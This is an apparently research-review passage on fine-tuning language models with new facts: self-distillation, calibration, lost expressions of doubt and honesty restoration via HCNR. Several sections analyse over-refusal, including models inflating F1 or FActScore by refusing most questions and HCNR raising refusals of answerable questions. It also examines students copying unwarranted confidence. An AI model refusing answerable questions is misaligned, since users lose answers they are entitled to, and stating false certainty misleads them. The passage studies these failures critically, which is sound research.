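Kaplan and colleagues adapted the method to facts in three steps.

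1. Fine-tune the model for one pass on 8,000 facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format.
2. Freeze a copy of the model at that point. Researchers call the copy the teacher and the model in training the student.
3. Continue training the student on the 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's outputs.

The loss in the third step is

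$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\bigl(p_T^{(\tau)} \,\|\, p_\theta^{(\tau)}\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, $p_T$ and $p_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and the KL term is an average over the tokens in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison if it is below 1, and flattens them if it is above 1. Kaplan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\tau$ to 0.5.

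The student can still learn new facts, even though the task loss and the penalty favour different probabilities for each one. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.69 to Bergadena being in Italy and 0.31 to it being in Greece, and the training answer is Greece. With $\tau = 1$ for simplicity, the task loss is lowest when Greece has a probability of 1, and the penalty is lowest at 0.31. With $\lambda = 1$, their sum is lowest at the midpoint, $(1 + 0.31)/2 = 0.655$. The training answer always ends up with at least half of the probability, however much the teacher gave to another answer. The student can therefore give the new answer whenever it picks its most probable one, while keeping some of the probability the teacher gave to the alternatives. At $\tau = 0.5$, Greece ends at about 0.68. Ordinary fine-tuning would keep raising it towards 1.

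### How much the copy protects

The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen 2.5-1.5B. As before, the old facts are known facts left out of training, and the new facts are tested with the training questions.

| Method | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Self-distillation from a frozen copy | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Training on known facts only | 95.8 | Not taught |

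Self-distillation kept 12.8 points more of the old facts and learned 1.2 points fewer of the new ones. LoRA, the best of the weight constraints, kept 83.4% of the old facts. Learning less cannot explain the difference. A model that learned 93.4% of the new facts would keep about 78% of the old ones if it followed the straight line that described the partly frozen models in the previous section.

Self-distillation still leaves some damage, which Kaplan and colleagues put at about 2 points, measured from an early-training peak of 93% accuracy. Compared with a model trained only on known facts, the new facts lower accuracy by 5 points under self-distillation and by almost 18 under ordinary fine-tuning.

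The results were similar in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on old facts was 85–86% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 95% with self-distillation. The benefit was greater for MaybeKnown facts, which the models had recalled correctly under only some prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on these by 18 to 19 points, and self-distillation prevented about 90% of that loss.

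The results were different for WeaklyKnown facts, which the model never gives as its most probable answer. The 1.5B model got 15–17% of them right before training, 13% after self-distillation and 14% after ordinary fine-tuning. After training on known facts alone, it got only 4–5% right. Filtering out unknown facts therefore has a drawback that would not show up in a test on well-known facts.

These test facts were all of the same four kinds as the training facts: the country a place is in, a country's capital, a work's language and a work's country of origin. Learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of kinds of fact absent from training. Those would be a harder test for a frozen copy, because the training questions would resemble them less.

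The strength of the penalty still involves a trade-off, mostly between forgetting and training time. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 0.5, the model learned quickly and forgot more. At 1.5 it forgot less, but it needed many more passes through the data before its accuracy on the new facts levelled off. A developer who stopped every run after the same number of passes could wrongly conclude that the stronger penalty had prevented the model from learning the facts, when it had only slowed the learning.

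The choice of copy also matters. A copy of the original model, frozen before fine-tuning, led to the slowest learning and the lowest accuracy on old facts. It had not learned the question format, so the penalty probably made the task harder for the student to learn. A copy taken after one pass worked best, and later copies protected old facts less.

### Why restricting outputs can work better than restricting weights

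Earlier evidence suggested that output change predicts forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether output change causes forgetting by choosing training labels that kept the change small. They trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to classify digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways.

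Reinforcement learning, which rewarded any right answer, caused less forgetting of the clothing task than supervised training on arbitrarily chosen right answers. The researchers then worked out the fully correct labels that would change the network's outputs least. If the network had given a picture of a 4 a probability of 0.5 for "4" and 0.2 for "8", both right answers, these labels would keep that ratio of five to two. Supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The protection therefore came from the small change in outputs, not from the training algorithm.

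The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is looser in language models. *Retaining by Doing* found cases where a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting, although it estimated the divergence from only 100 examples. Learning facts also differs from the digit task, because a new fact has only one right answer, so training cannot settle on another correct answer closer to the model's original outputs.

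But the model does not have to give the new answer a probability near 100%. Suppose the right answer starts at 1%. Raising it to 50%, with the other answers shrinking in proportion, produces a KL divergence of 0.64 from the original outputs, while raising it to 99% produces 4.5. Most of the output change in ordinary fine-tuning may therefore come from raising the probability of an answer that is already the most likely one.

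The simplified memory used earlier shows how that could harm an old fact. Bergadena starts with a score of 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, and its key has an overlap of 0.8 with Milan's. Training until Greece has a probability of 99% moves each of Milan's scores by about 2.2. Stopping at 65.5%, where the penalty balances the task loss, moves them by about 0.6. In this memory, even the smaller shift is just enough to make Greece score higher than Italy for Milan, but a fact whose correct answer had a bigger lead would stay correct.

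A weight penalty also holds back training, but it favours the wrong kind of change. Think of Bergadena's key as a part that it shares with Milan, of length 0.8, and a part of its own, of length 0.6. The memory can learn the new fact in either of two ways:

- It can write along the whole key. This is the smallest change that works, and Milan's scores move by 0.8 of the amount that Bergadena's do.
- It can write only along Bergadena's own part. Milan's scores then do not move at all, but the change has to be $1/0.6$, or 1.67 times, as large.

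A penalty on the size of weight changes favours writing along the whole key, which is the harmful change. A penalty on outputs can favour the harmless change if the training data includes a known city, such as Rome, that shares the same part of the key. Writing along the whole key would then disturb the answer about Rome and raise the penalty. This is a more concrete version of Kaplan and colleagues' explanation that interference consists of shifts in the scores of answers, which a penalty on outputs acts on directly.

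The Rome example cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning also trains on known cities with their correct answers. The model kept 99% of those answers but still lost many of the facts left out of training. Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty to known and new questions together. Applying it to one group at a time would show whether the protection comes mainly from keeping known answers stable or from limiting certainty about new ones.

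To find out which outputs matter, they used 10,000 name-like invented places and applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. These tokens made up about 0.05% of the vocabulary but held over 90% of the probability. Forgetting fell to about 3 points, and the model learned as fast as with the full penalty. When the penalty applied to 76 random tokens instead, forgetting stayed at about 10 points, the same as under ordinary fine-tuning. The protection therefore comes from preserving the probabilities of plausible answers, such as the other countries Bergadena might be in.

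In the same experiment, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much the model's plausible answers for invented and real places overlapped. They paired questions that had the same right answer, one about an invented place and one about a real place. Before training, the model's most probable tokens for the two questions overlapped by about 45%. The overlap fell to 17% under ordinary fine-tuning and 36% with self-distillation.

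If the benefit in these results comes mainly from limiting the model's certainty, developers might get it more simply with label smoothing, which needs no teacher. This standard technique trains the model towards, say, 70% probability on the right answer and spreads the rest evenly over the alternatives. The evidence on plausible tokens gives some reason to expect a teacher to do better, but a direct comparison would be easy to run.

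### A small test on ordinary instructions

Kaplan and colleagues also tried self-distillation on the 15,000 Alpaca instructions and responses, with the same settings. At the end of training, accuracy on old facts was 1.7 points below the highest value any run reached, compared with 7.4 points below under ordinary fine-tuning. A judge model picked the self-distilled model's responses over the reference responses 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

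The difference in response quality is too small to be meaningful. It was measured on 200 instructions, and the untrained model's score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% across evaluations. The final gap of 5.7 points on the 229 questions about old facts amounts to 13 questions.

Early stopping compares better with self-distillation here than in the main experiment. The highest accuracy on old facts in any run, 86.9%, came from ordinary fine-tuning after its third pass through the data. Self-distillation finished at 85.2% after five. Kaplan and colleagues compared response quality after the fourth pass, when ordinary fine-tuning had already dropped to 80.3% and self-distillation stood at 84.3%. A developer who tested old facts after every pass could have stopped the ordinary run after the third and kept the 86.9% accuracy, though perhaps with lower response quality. The Alpaca results also do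 not include how many new facts each model learned, so they are better evidence that self-distillation is safe for ordinary instruction data than that it avoids a trade-off there.

### Repairing the model afterwards

A frozen copy can also restore what training has already damaged. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an attempt to build an assistant that knows the company's internal documents. The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, which already follows instructions well, and trained it on the documents, with or without general chat data mixed in. Then they used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher. The fine-tuned model, called the student, wrote responses to chat prompts unrelated to the documents, and training moved its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This training is called on-policy because the student writes the responses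 itself. The table gives scores in percent.

| Stage | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41 | 83 |

The researchers applied this constraint after the model had learned from the documents, so it cannot have worked by blocking that learning. The model's score on the documents even rose, from 36% to 41%. However, the test of old abilities measured instruction following, not memory for facts. Chat prompts might do little to restore a damaged memory of a fact if answering them doesn't require that fact.

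On-policy training, in which a model learns from responses it generates as it trains, seems to matter. When Thinking Machines used ordinary fine-tuning to train a model on a fixed set of its own responses, its instruction-following got worse, even though those responses reflected the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. They suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so the model drifts, and the fixed responses match its current behaviour less and less. A frozen teacher that evaluates fresh responses can correct the drift, but when Shenfeld and colleagues tried this on models that had learned new skills, it restored only part of the lost ability.

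### A teacher that has the answer

In the other form of self-distillation, the teacher supplies the new knowledge. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes this "privileged" teacher from the "earlier" teacher that Thinking Machines used. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld and colleagues call their version self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). For each training question, SDFT works as follows.

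1. Give the teacher the question along with an example of a good response, and ask it to answer in its own words. For new facts, the example consists of the source article and the correct answer.
2. Give the student the question alone, and let it write a response.
3. At each token of that response, compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's, and train the student to reduce the KL divergence between them.
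4. Update the teacher's weights towards a slow-moving average of the student's.

Nothing in this procedure keeps the student near its old outputs. *iSDFT* (2026) calls it a "maximum-plasticity choice", because the loss is lowest when the student matches the informed teacher completely. Any protection for old knowledge must come from the teacher staying close to the original model. The teacher did stay close on a task about choosing the right software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% as the teacher, with a demonstration in its prompt. The teacher's outputs had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

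In the experiment on the natural disasters of 2025, SDFT produced the best fine-tuned model, with 89% of its answers to new questions fully correct. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 9 points on those questions and by 18 on indirect ones, so it had learned the facts in a more usable form. The teacher needed both the article and the answer in its prompt, because the student reached only 75% when the teacher had the article alone.

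Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting after teaching skills, but not after teaching these facts. In the skills tests, SDFT preserved general benchmark scores much better than ordinary fine-tuning. The nearest evidence on forgetting after teaching facts is Gao and colleagues' experiment with deliberately false ones. With their informed teacher, a student trained on direct questions still lost 35 points on neighbouring old facts. That is far more than the loss with Kaplan's frozen copy, although false facts about well-known subjects are a harsher test than unfamiliar facts.

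The informed form also takes more computation. SDFT used about 2.5 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long, because the student generates responses during training. A frozen copy that scores existing answers needs only an extra forward pass, which by the usual rule of thumb adds about a third to the computation. SDFT also depends on how well the model can use a demonstration. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion.

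Students sometimes pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher. Some of the SDFT models began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although nobody had given them a text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss. A student could also copy the teacher's certainty, which would be harder to spot.

### Confidence without the evidence for it

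In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined that possibility. They asked models to end each response with a confidence percentage or score, then trained the models with informed teachers.

Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and let $\mu_T(x, z)$ be the teacher's chance when it also has the information $z$. A calibrated student would state $\mu(x)$. Training instead moves it towards the teacher's confidence, which reflects $\mu_T(x, z)$. The student cannot see $z$, so the closest it can come is the teacher's average over the information it might have received. Developers choose that information because it helps, so

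$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\mu_T(x, z)\bigr] > \mu(x),$$

and a student that matches the teacher will be overconfident by the difference. Zhang and colleagues add that extra information makes the teacher's responses less varied. Matching them sharpens the student's token probabilities as well as raising its stated confidence.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, including a corrected method, CaOPD. The last column gives the chance that a right answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one.

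| Test and method | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before training | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 0.559 | 0.307 |
| Science, SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.387 |
| Science, CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.599 |
| Tool use, before training | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.396 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.085 |
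| Tool use, CaOPD | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.555 |

After SDFT the model was severely overconfident, with 97% confidence and 49% accuracy on science questions. But the gap between confidence and accuracy had been slightly wider before training. Zhang and colleagues' figures show it narrowing in all four combinations of model and task, because accuracy rose by more than confidence did, although they write that distillation widened it. The calibration error and Brier score also improved a little.

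The ranking of answers got much worse in one case. On tool use, the model gave almost every answer the maximum confidence, and the right answer had strictly higher confidence than the wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs. Unlike AUROC, this measure gives no credit for ties, but even if all the other pairs were ties, AUROC would be only 0.54. A user could learn almost nothing from these scores. The ranking also worsened on science questions in a second model, Olmo-3-7B, but improved in the other two cases.

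Models can also become overconfident without an informed teacher. Zhang and colleagues compared SDPO, another method with an informed teacher, against GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and has no teacher. SDPO had lower calibration error in three of four comparisons. The argument about missing information gives a good reason to expect overconfident students, but these results do not show that informed teachers make calibration worse than other training would.

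CaOPD removes the mismatch by changing the confidence that the student learns to state. For each training question, it works as follows.

1. Sample several responses from the student, without the extra information, and check how many are right.
2. Replace the confidence statement in the student's response with that success rate. If three of eight responses were right, the statement becomes 0.375.
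3. Make the same replacement in the example that the teacher receives.
4. Train the student to match the teacher as before.

With CaOPD, the student still learns how to answer from the informed teacher, but it learns how confident to be from how often its own answers are correct. Eight samples per question were enough to estimate this. Accuracy did not suffer, as SDPO and a version of CaOPD built on it both reached about 80% on science questions. Two reinforcement-learning methods that directly penalise poor calibration reached only 62–66%. On tool use, CaOPD's average confidence came within a point of its accuracy, but this was because overconfidence on some questions offset underconfidence on others, and the calibration error was still 0.228. CaOPD also needs a reliable way to check answers, which is easy for facts with a known answer and harder for open-ended writing.

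These tests used new questions about science and tools, where the student would never have the teacher's hint. Teaching facts is different because the hint is what the student is supposed to learn. If a museum's model copies the teacher's certainty about who painted *The Amber Ferry* and has also learned the answer, its certainty is justified. But it could become just as certain about catalogue entries it failed to learn, or about paintings that were never in the catalogue. Testing it only on the catalogue would miss its false certainty about those other paintings.

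### Losing the expressions of doubt

An informed teacher can also remove doubt from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted uses of ten words that often signal uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". On 100 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used these words an average of 182.5 times per response when working alone and 8.8 times with a full solution in its prompt. The responses with the solution were also much shorter, at about 1,900 tokens instead of 13,000, but the words still became rarer relative to length, falling from about 14 per thousand tokens to 5.

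To see whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses, written either unaided or with the solution in view. Training on responses the model had written unaided lowered its score on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, only from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on those written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. Wrong answers cannot explain this drop, since all the responses were correct. The model had learned a brisk style of reasoning that works for someone who already has the solution.

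On-policy training with an informed teacher did similar damage, cutting the same model's AIME24 score by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw less of the solution or when its weights were frozen. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, the two can make each other increasingly confident. But Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from a slowly updated teacher than from a frozen one, so the best choice seems to depend on the task.

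To test the cause more directly, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning, and performance fell, though by less. This supports the idea that expressing doubt helps a model catch its own mistakes. But the penalty also shortened the responses, so some of the drop may have come from the model doing less work on each problem.

Removing doubt did no harm, and sometimes helped, when the test problems closely resembled those in training. Self-distillation had improved scores on a chemistry set with only six types of problem. In maths, with 128 training problems or fewer, it quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter, but with 512 problems it fell behind ordinary reinforcement learning. On problems unlike those in training, it did worst when the training set had been smallest. Doubt is therefore most useful on unfamiliar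 questions, where it also matters most that a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge.

The damage depends on how much information the teacher receives. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on medical questions using demonstrations with only short answers. SDFT kept most of the model's long reasoning, with average response length falling from 4,612 tokens to 4,180, and raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened responses to 3,273 tokens and lowered accuracy to 23.5%. Kim and colleagues likewise found that a model given only the final part of a solution, without the reasoning behind it, still used about 160 words expressing doubt per response.

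These experiments concern how models reason, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model will admit that it doesn't know a fact. A model could stop using words such as "wait" in the middle of a calculation and still decline questions it cannot answer.

### Confidence under a frozen copy

A frozen copy avoids this source of overconfidence because it has no information that the student will lack. It might make the student underconfident about new facts. By the calculation for Bergadena, training would settle at a probability of about 0.68 for the new answer. If the model gave all its new answers that probability and got 93.4% of them right, its expected calibration error on those facts would be about 0.25. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it would make facts the model has learned look like guesses.

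For other questions, the penalty preserves whatever the copy already does. Kaplan and colleagues froze their copy after training it on 8,000 questions that all had answers. If that training had taught the copy to answer regardless of what it knows, the penalty would help preserve that habit. A museum could instead freeze a model that says "I don't know" about unfamiliar paintings. The penalty would then make the catalogue's answers somewhat harder for the student to learn, but it might help the student keep declining questions about paintings outside the catalogue.

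Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence or abstention. Both would be easy to add to their experiment. Researchers could use the probabilities that the models assign to answers to compute calibration error and AUROC, separately for old and new facts. They could also train a copy of the model to decline some questions, then test whether the student keeps that ability as it learns.

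## Whether a fine-tuned model can still say that it does not know

A fine-tuned model that stops saying it does not know may have lost the ability to recognise what it does not know, or only the habit of saying so. It would have to relearn the ability, but restoring some weights to their old values might be enough to bring back the habit. Little research has examined how ordinary fine-tuning data makes models less likely to abstain from answering, according to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces the behaviour to individual training examples.

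### Evidence that self-knowledge survives

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. They measured honesty with FalseQA, where half of the questions rest on a false premise and the model should decline to answer or object to the premise. Honesty fell markedly as the model learned the task with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so LoRA's limit on weight changes did not prevent the loss.

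The researchers then looked for the cause in two ways. First, they trained the fine-tuned model to say "I don't know" to questions it could not answer. Its honesty score rebounded after only 60 training steps, which they take as a sign that the model's self-knowledge was still there.

Second, Shi and colleagues trained probes to tell FalseQA's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones using the model's activations. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model worked well at every layer, and so did probes trained on the original model and applied to the fine-tuned one without retraining. Fine-tuning had therefore barely changed how the activations distinguish the two kinds of question. They conclude that the model still represents the limits of its knowledge and has lost only the ability to express them.

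The fast rebound is the weaker evidence, because models that have hardly shown this behaviour before can also learn it quickly. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, used LoRA to train Llama 2 models to express uncertainty about questions that have no definite answer. Training cut the 13-billion-parameter base model's error rate from 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 28%. Base models began to improve with about 256 examples.

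The probe results are stronger, but they concern an unusual kind of ignorance. One FalseQA question asks why human blood is colourless, and its answerable partner asks why blood is red. A model can reject the first question because it knows the colour of blood, which is a different ability from noticing that it doesn't know where the town of Benedict is. A probe might also respond to words that rarely occur together.

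Shi and colleagues moved their probes from one model to another but kept the same kind of question. Changing the kind of question mattered in *You Only Pass Once* (2026), where a probe trained to decide when Mistral-7B should abstain beat a prompting baseline by 11.3 points on familiar kinds of question but fell 2.2 points behind it on unfamiliar ones. The FalseQA probes are therefore good evidence that a fine-tuned model can still recognise false premises, but weaker evidence that it can recognise gaps in its own knowledge. A more direct test would train a probe on which ordinary facts the original model can recall, then apply it after the model has learned new ones.

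### Returning selected neurons to their old values

If fine-tuning damages only a model's ability to say that it does not know, undoing a small part of the fine-tuning might be enough to restore it. Shi and colleagues do this with a method called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), where a neuron means one row of a weight matrix. The method uses 128 examples of honest answering and 128 examples of the task.

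1. Score each neuron's importance for honesty, $s^{\text{hon}}$, and for the task, $s^{\text{task}}$. Both scores are Fisher information, the measure that elastic weight consolidation uses to decide which weights to hold in place.
2. Rank the neurons in each matrix by $r = s^{\text{hon}} \log (s^{\text{hon}} / s^{\text{task}})$ and keep the top half. A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets $4 \ln 4 \approx 5.5$. One that scores 5 for both gets 0, so the method passes over it even though it matters more for honesty.
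3. Measure how far fine-tuning moved these candidates, relative to their size, and keep the 40% of matrices where they moved most. About 20% of the model's parameters remain selected.
4. Return the selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning.
5. Adjust them slightly to compensate for the neurons that stay changed. The adjustment aims to reduce the difference between the repaired and original layers' outputs on the honesty examples, $\lVert W^{\text{hc}}X - W^{\text{orig}}X\rVert^2$.

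The last step is necessary because the restored neurons work alongside others that fine-tuning has changed. This step also accounts for interactions between weights, which elastic weight consolidation ignores.

The table shows how much each part contributes to the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, averaged over five test sets. MedMCQA is a set of medical exam questions that the researchers used as a second fine-tuning task.

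| Repair | Gap after HotpotQA | Gap after MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 34.6 |
| Random neurons returned | 23.0 | 35.1 |
| Selected neurons returned | 33.1 | 41.8 |
| Random neurons returned, with compensation | 36.3 | 40.4 |
| Selected neurons returned, with compensation | 42.6 | 46.2 |

After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, restoring the selected neurons widened the gap by only 2 points, and compensation, which brings the layers' outputs back towards their old values, added almost 10 more. After fine-tuning on MedMCQA, restoring the neurons accounted for most of the gain. HCNR therefore relies on both steps, and compensation contributed more in one of the two cases.

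The repair barely changed accuracy on the fine-tuning task, which went from 30.65% to 30.30% on HotpotQA and from 10.30% to 10.33% on MedMCQA. By comparison, training the model on "I don't know" examples lowered HotpotQA accuracy to 27.05%. But these scores come from the task's test questions, so they don't show whether the repair erased particular facts learned during fine-tuning. The MedMCQA score was also already so low that the repair had little room to lower it.

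According to the paper's abstract, HCNR recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty. The main results table has no scores from before fine-tuning, which are needed to calculate what share of the loss was recovered. The figure may instead be an improvement relative to the damaged models, since average F1 scores and refusal gaps rose 28% to 40% above those models' values.

### How refusing everything earns a good score

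F1, the other measure of honesty in this study, combines two quantities. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A model that refuses everything has a recall of 1. If half of the questions are unanswerable, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5$, or about 67%. Its refusal gap is zero, because it refuses answerable and unanswerable questions at the same rate.

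Four of the five test sets have almost equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Three of them, FalseQA, NEC and RefuNQ, belong to UnknownBench, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) present in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*. The fourth, KUQ, comes from Amayuelas and colleagues. The fifth set, SelfAware, has more than twice as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones. It comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023).

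The last two columns of the table are for "rehearsal", a method that Shi and colleagues use for comparison. It mixes some "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training data.

| Test set | Unanswerable | Answerable | F1 from refusing everything | F1, rehearsal | Refusal gap, rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 2,365 | 2,365 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 2.3 |
| NEC | 2,078 | 2,072 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 1.4 |
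| RefuNQ | 2,173 | 2,266 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 6.8 |
| KUQ | 3,437 | 3,447 | 66.6 | 69.3 | 11.8 |
| SelfAware | 1,032 | 2,337 | 46.9 | 48.5 | 6.3 |

On all five sets, the rehearsed model's F1 is close to what a model that refused every question would score, even on SelfAware, where that score is much lower. Its F1 is well above that of the unrepaired model, which scored 56.5 on FalseQA and 35.5 on NEC, but its refusal gap is far worse. The rehearsed model still answered 29.15% of HotpotQA questions correctly, so it had not stopped answering altogether. It may have learned to answer questions that look like its training task and refuse most others.

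F1 and the refusal gap together reveal the two refusal rates behind them. If a model refuses a share $u$ of the unanswerable questions and a share $a$ of the answerable ones, then on a balanced set

$$F_1 = \frac{2u}{1 + u + a}.$$

Solving this along with $u - a = \text{gap}$ gives both rates, which are about 99% and 97% for rehearsal on FalseQA. The next table gives the results of the same calculation, adjusted for each set's balance, for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA before and after HCNR, assuming that the tests kept the proportions of the full sets.

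| Test set | Unanswerable refused, before → after | Answerable refused, before → after | Refusal gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% → 89% | 26% → 71% | 23.3 → 17.6 |
| NEC | 24% → 82% | 10% → 46% | 13.8 → 35.8 |
| RefuNQ | 20% → 81% | 3% → 43% | 17.1 → 38.0 |
| KUQ | 54% → 92% | 4% → 30% | 50.1 → 62.0 |
| SelfAware | 56% → 93% | 5% → 33% | 51.1 → 59.8 |

HCNR made the model much more likely to refuse in general. On four of the sets, refusals rose more for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the model became better at telling them apart. On FalseQA it became worse at this, although F1 rose from 56.5 to 68.3. The same thing happened after fine-tuning on MedMCQA, where the gap between the two refusal rates on FalseQA fell from 28.6 to 25.7. The probe evidence also came from FalseQA, so a signal that probes can easily detect did not lead to more selective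 refusal.

This also weakens the evidence from the 60-step rebound. In the main comparison, training on "I don't know" examples raised F1 on FalseQA to 68.6, but the gap shrank from 23.3 to 20.9. F1 could therefore recover quickly largely because the model learns to refuse more often.

The original model may have been just as cautious, in which case HCNR has restored its old behaviour, including any excess caution. Scores from before fine-tuning would show whether it was.

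### Which refusals are mistakes

The refusal gap can identify a model that refuses everything, but it also penalizes a model for declining answerable questions when it doesn't know the answer. RefuNQ takes its answerable questions from NaturalQuestions, and in Liu and colleagues' tests the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B answered 35.0% of them correctly. A perfectly honest model with that much knowledge would refuse the other 65%. If it also refused every unanswerable question, its gap would be only 35 points, while a model that guessed at every answerable question and refused every unanswerable one would score 100.

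HCNR's 43% refusal rate on RefuNQ's answerable questions could be largely appropriate. Its 71% refusal rate on FalseQA is harder to justify, since a model of this size should be able to explain why blood is red.

The unanswerable questions also differ from the gaps in knowledge that fine-tuning on new facts exposes. KUQ and SelfAware contain questions that nobody can answer, such as which stock will do best over the next ten years or whether we are alone in the universe. A model can learn to recognise such questions by topic. The questions in NEC are closer to ordinary ignorance. One, for example, is about the capital of an invented country called Eprurg. RefuNQ replaces a noun in a real question with an invented word. The right response to the questions in NEC and RefuNQ is still the same for every model, whereas the facts a museum's model lacks depend on its training.

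*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) avoids this problem by sorting test questions according to whether the initial model answers them correctly. The refined model should keep answering the known ones and decline the unknown ones. For a model that is learning new facts, this needs one more distinction, because a question that was unknown before training may have become known. The museum would have to report refusals separately for:

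- famous paintings whose painters the model could name before training, which it should still answer,
- paintings in the catalogue, which it should answer if it has learned them,
- real paintings that it could not attribute and that are not in the catalogue, which it should decline.

A high refusal rate on the second group would mean that the model is too cautious to give answers it has learned. A low rate on the third would mean that learning the catalogue has made it answer even when it doesn't know.

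Over-refusal can also inflate truthfulness scores for longer writing. FActScore, one measure of the biographies that Becker and colleagues collected, counts a refusal as completely accurate. The model trained with their main filtering method scored 76.4, compared with 34.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, but it refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies. The ones it did write averaged about 52.

### Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

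Another remedy changes the training answers without restricting how far the weights can move. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the unknown half of the training facts as "I don't know", which kept accuracy on the questions the model answered steady at 61.8%. The benefit is clearest when the results cover all test questions, as in this table for the end of training.

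| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The relabelled model's rate of wrong answers was 40 percentage points lower, and its rate of right answers was only about 4 points lower, so it was far from refusing everything. It declined 44% of the questions, which is reasonable given that about 36% of the facts were Unknown to the original model and another 17% were WeaklyKnown. A breakdown of the refusals by category would show how many were justified.

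A model trained on relabelled answers does not learn the new facts. If the museum relabelled its catalogue, it would train the model to say "I don't know" about the museum's own paintings. Relabelling is useful for questions that the museum does not need the model to answer. Kang and colleagues' experiments showed that the refusals also have to be paired with questions the model cannot answer, or it will not learn when to refuse.

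In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) keep the correct answers in the training data. They ask the model each training question once and compare its answer with the correct one. They add "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. In a second version, they replace the answer with an expression of uncertainty, much as in relabelling.

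In principle, the version that keeps the answers lets a model learn a fact and admit doubt about it. But the doubt reflects what the model knew before training. If the museum's model learns who painted *The Amber Ferry*, it also learns to say that it is unsure, and that label is out of date once it has learned the fact. The training data also still contains the new facts, so this version does not stop them from interfering with old ones. Zhang and colleagues trained for only one pass and tested whether models recognise uncertain answers, so it is unclear how many new facts the models retained.

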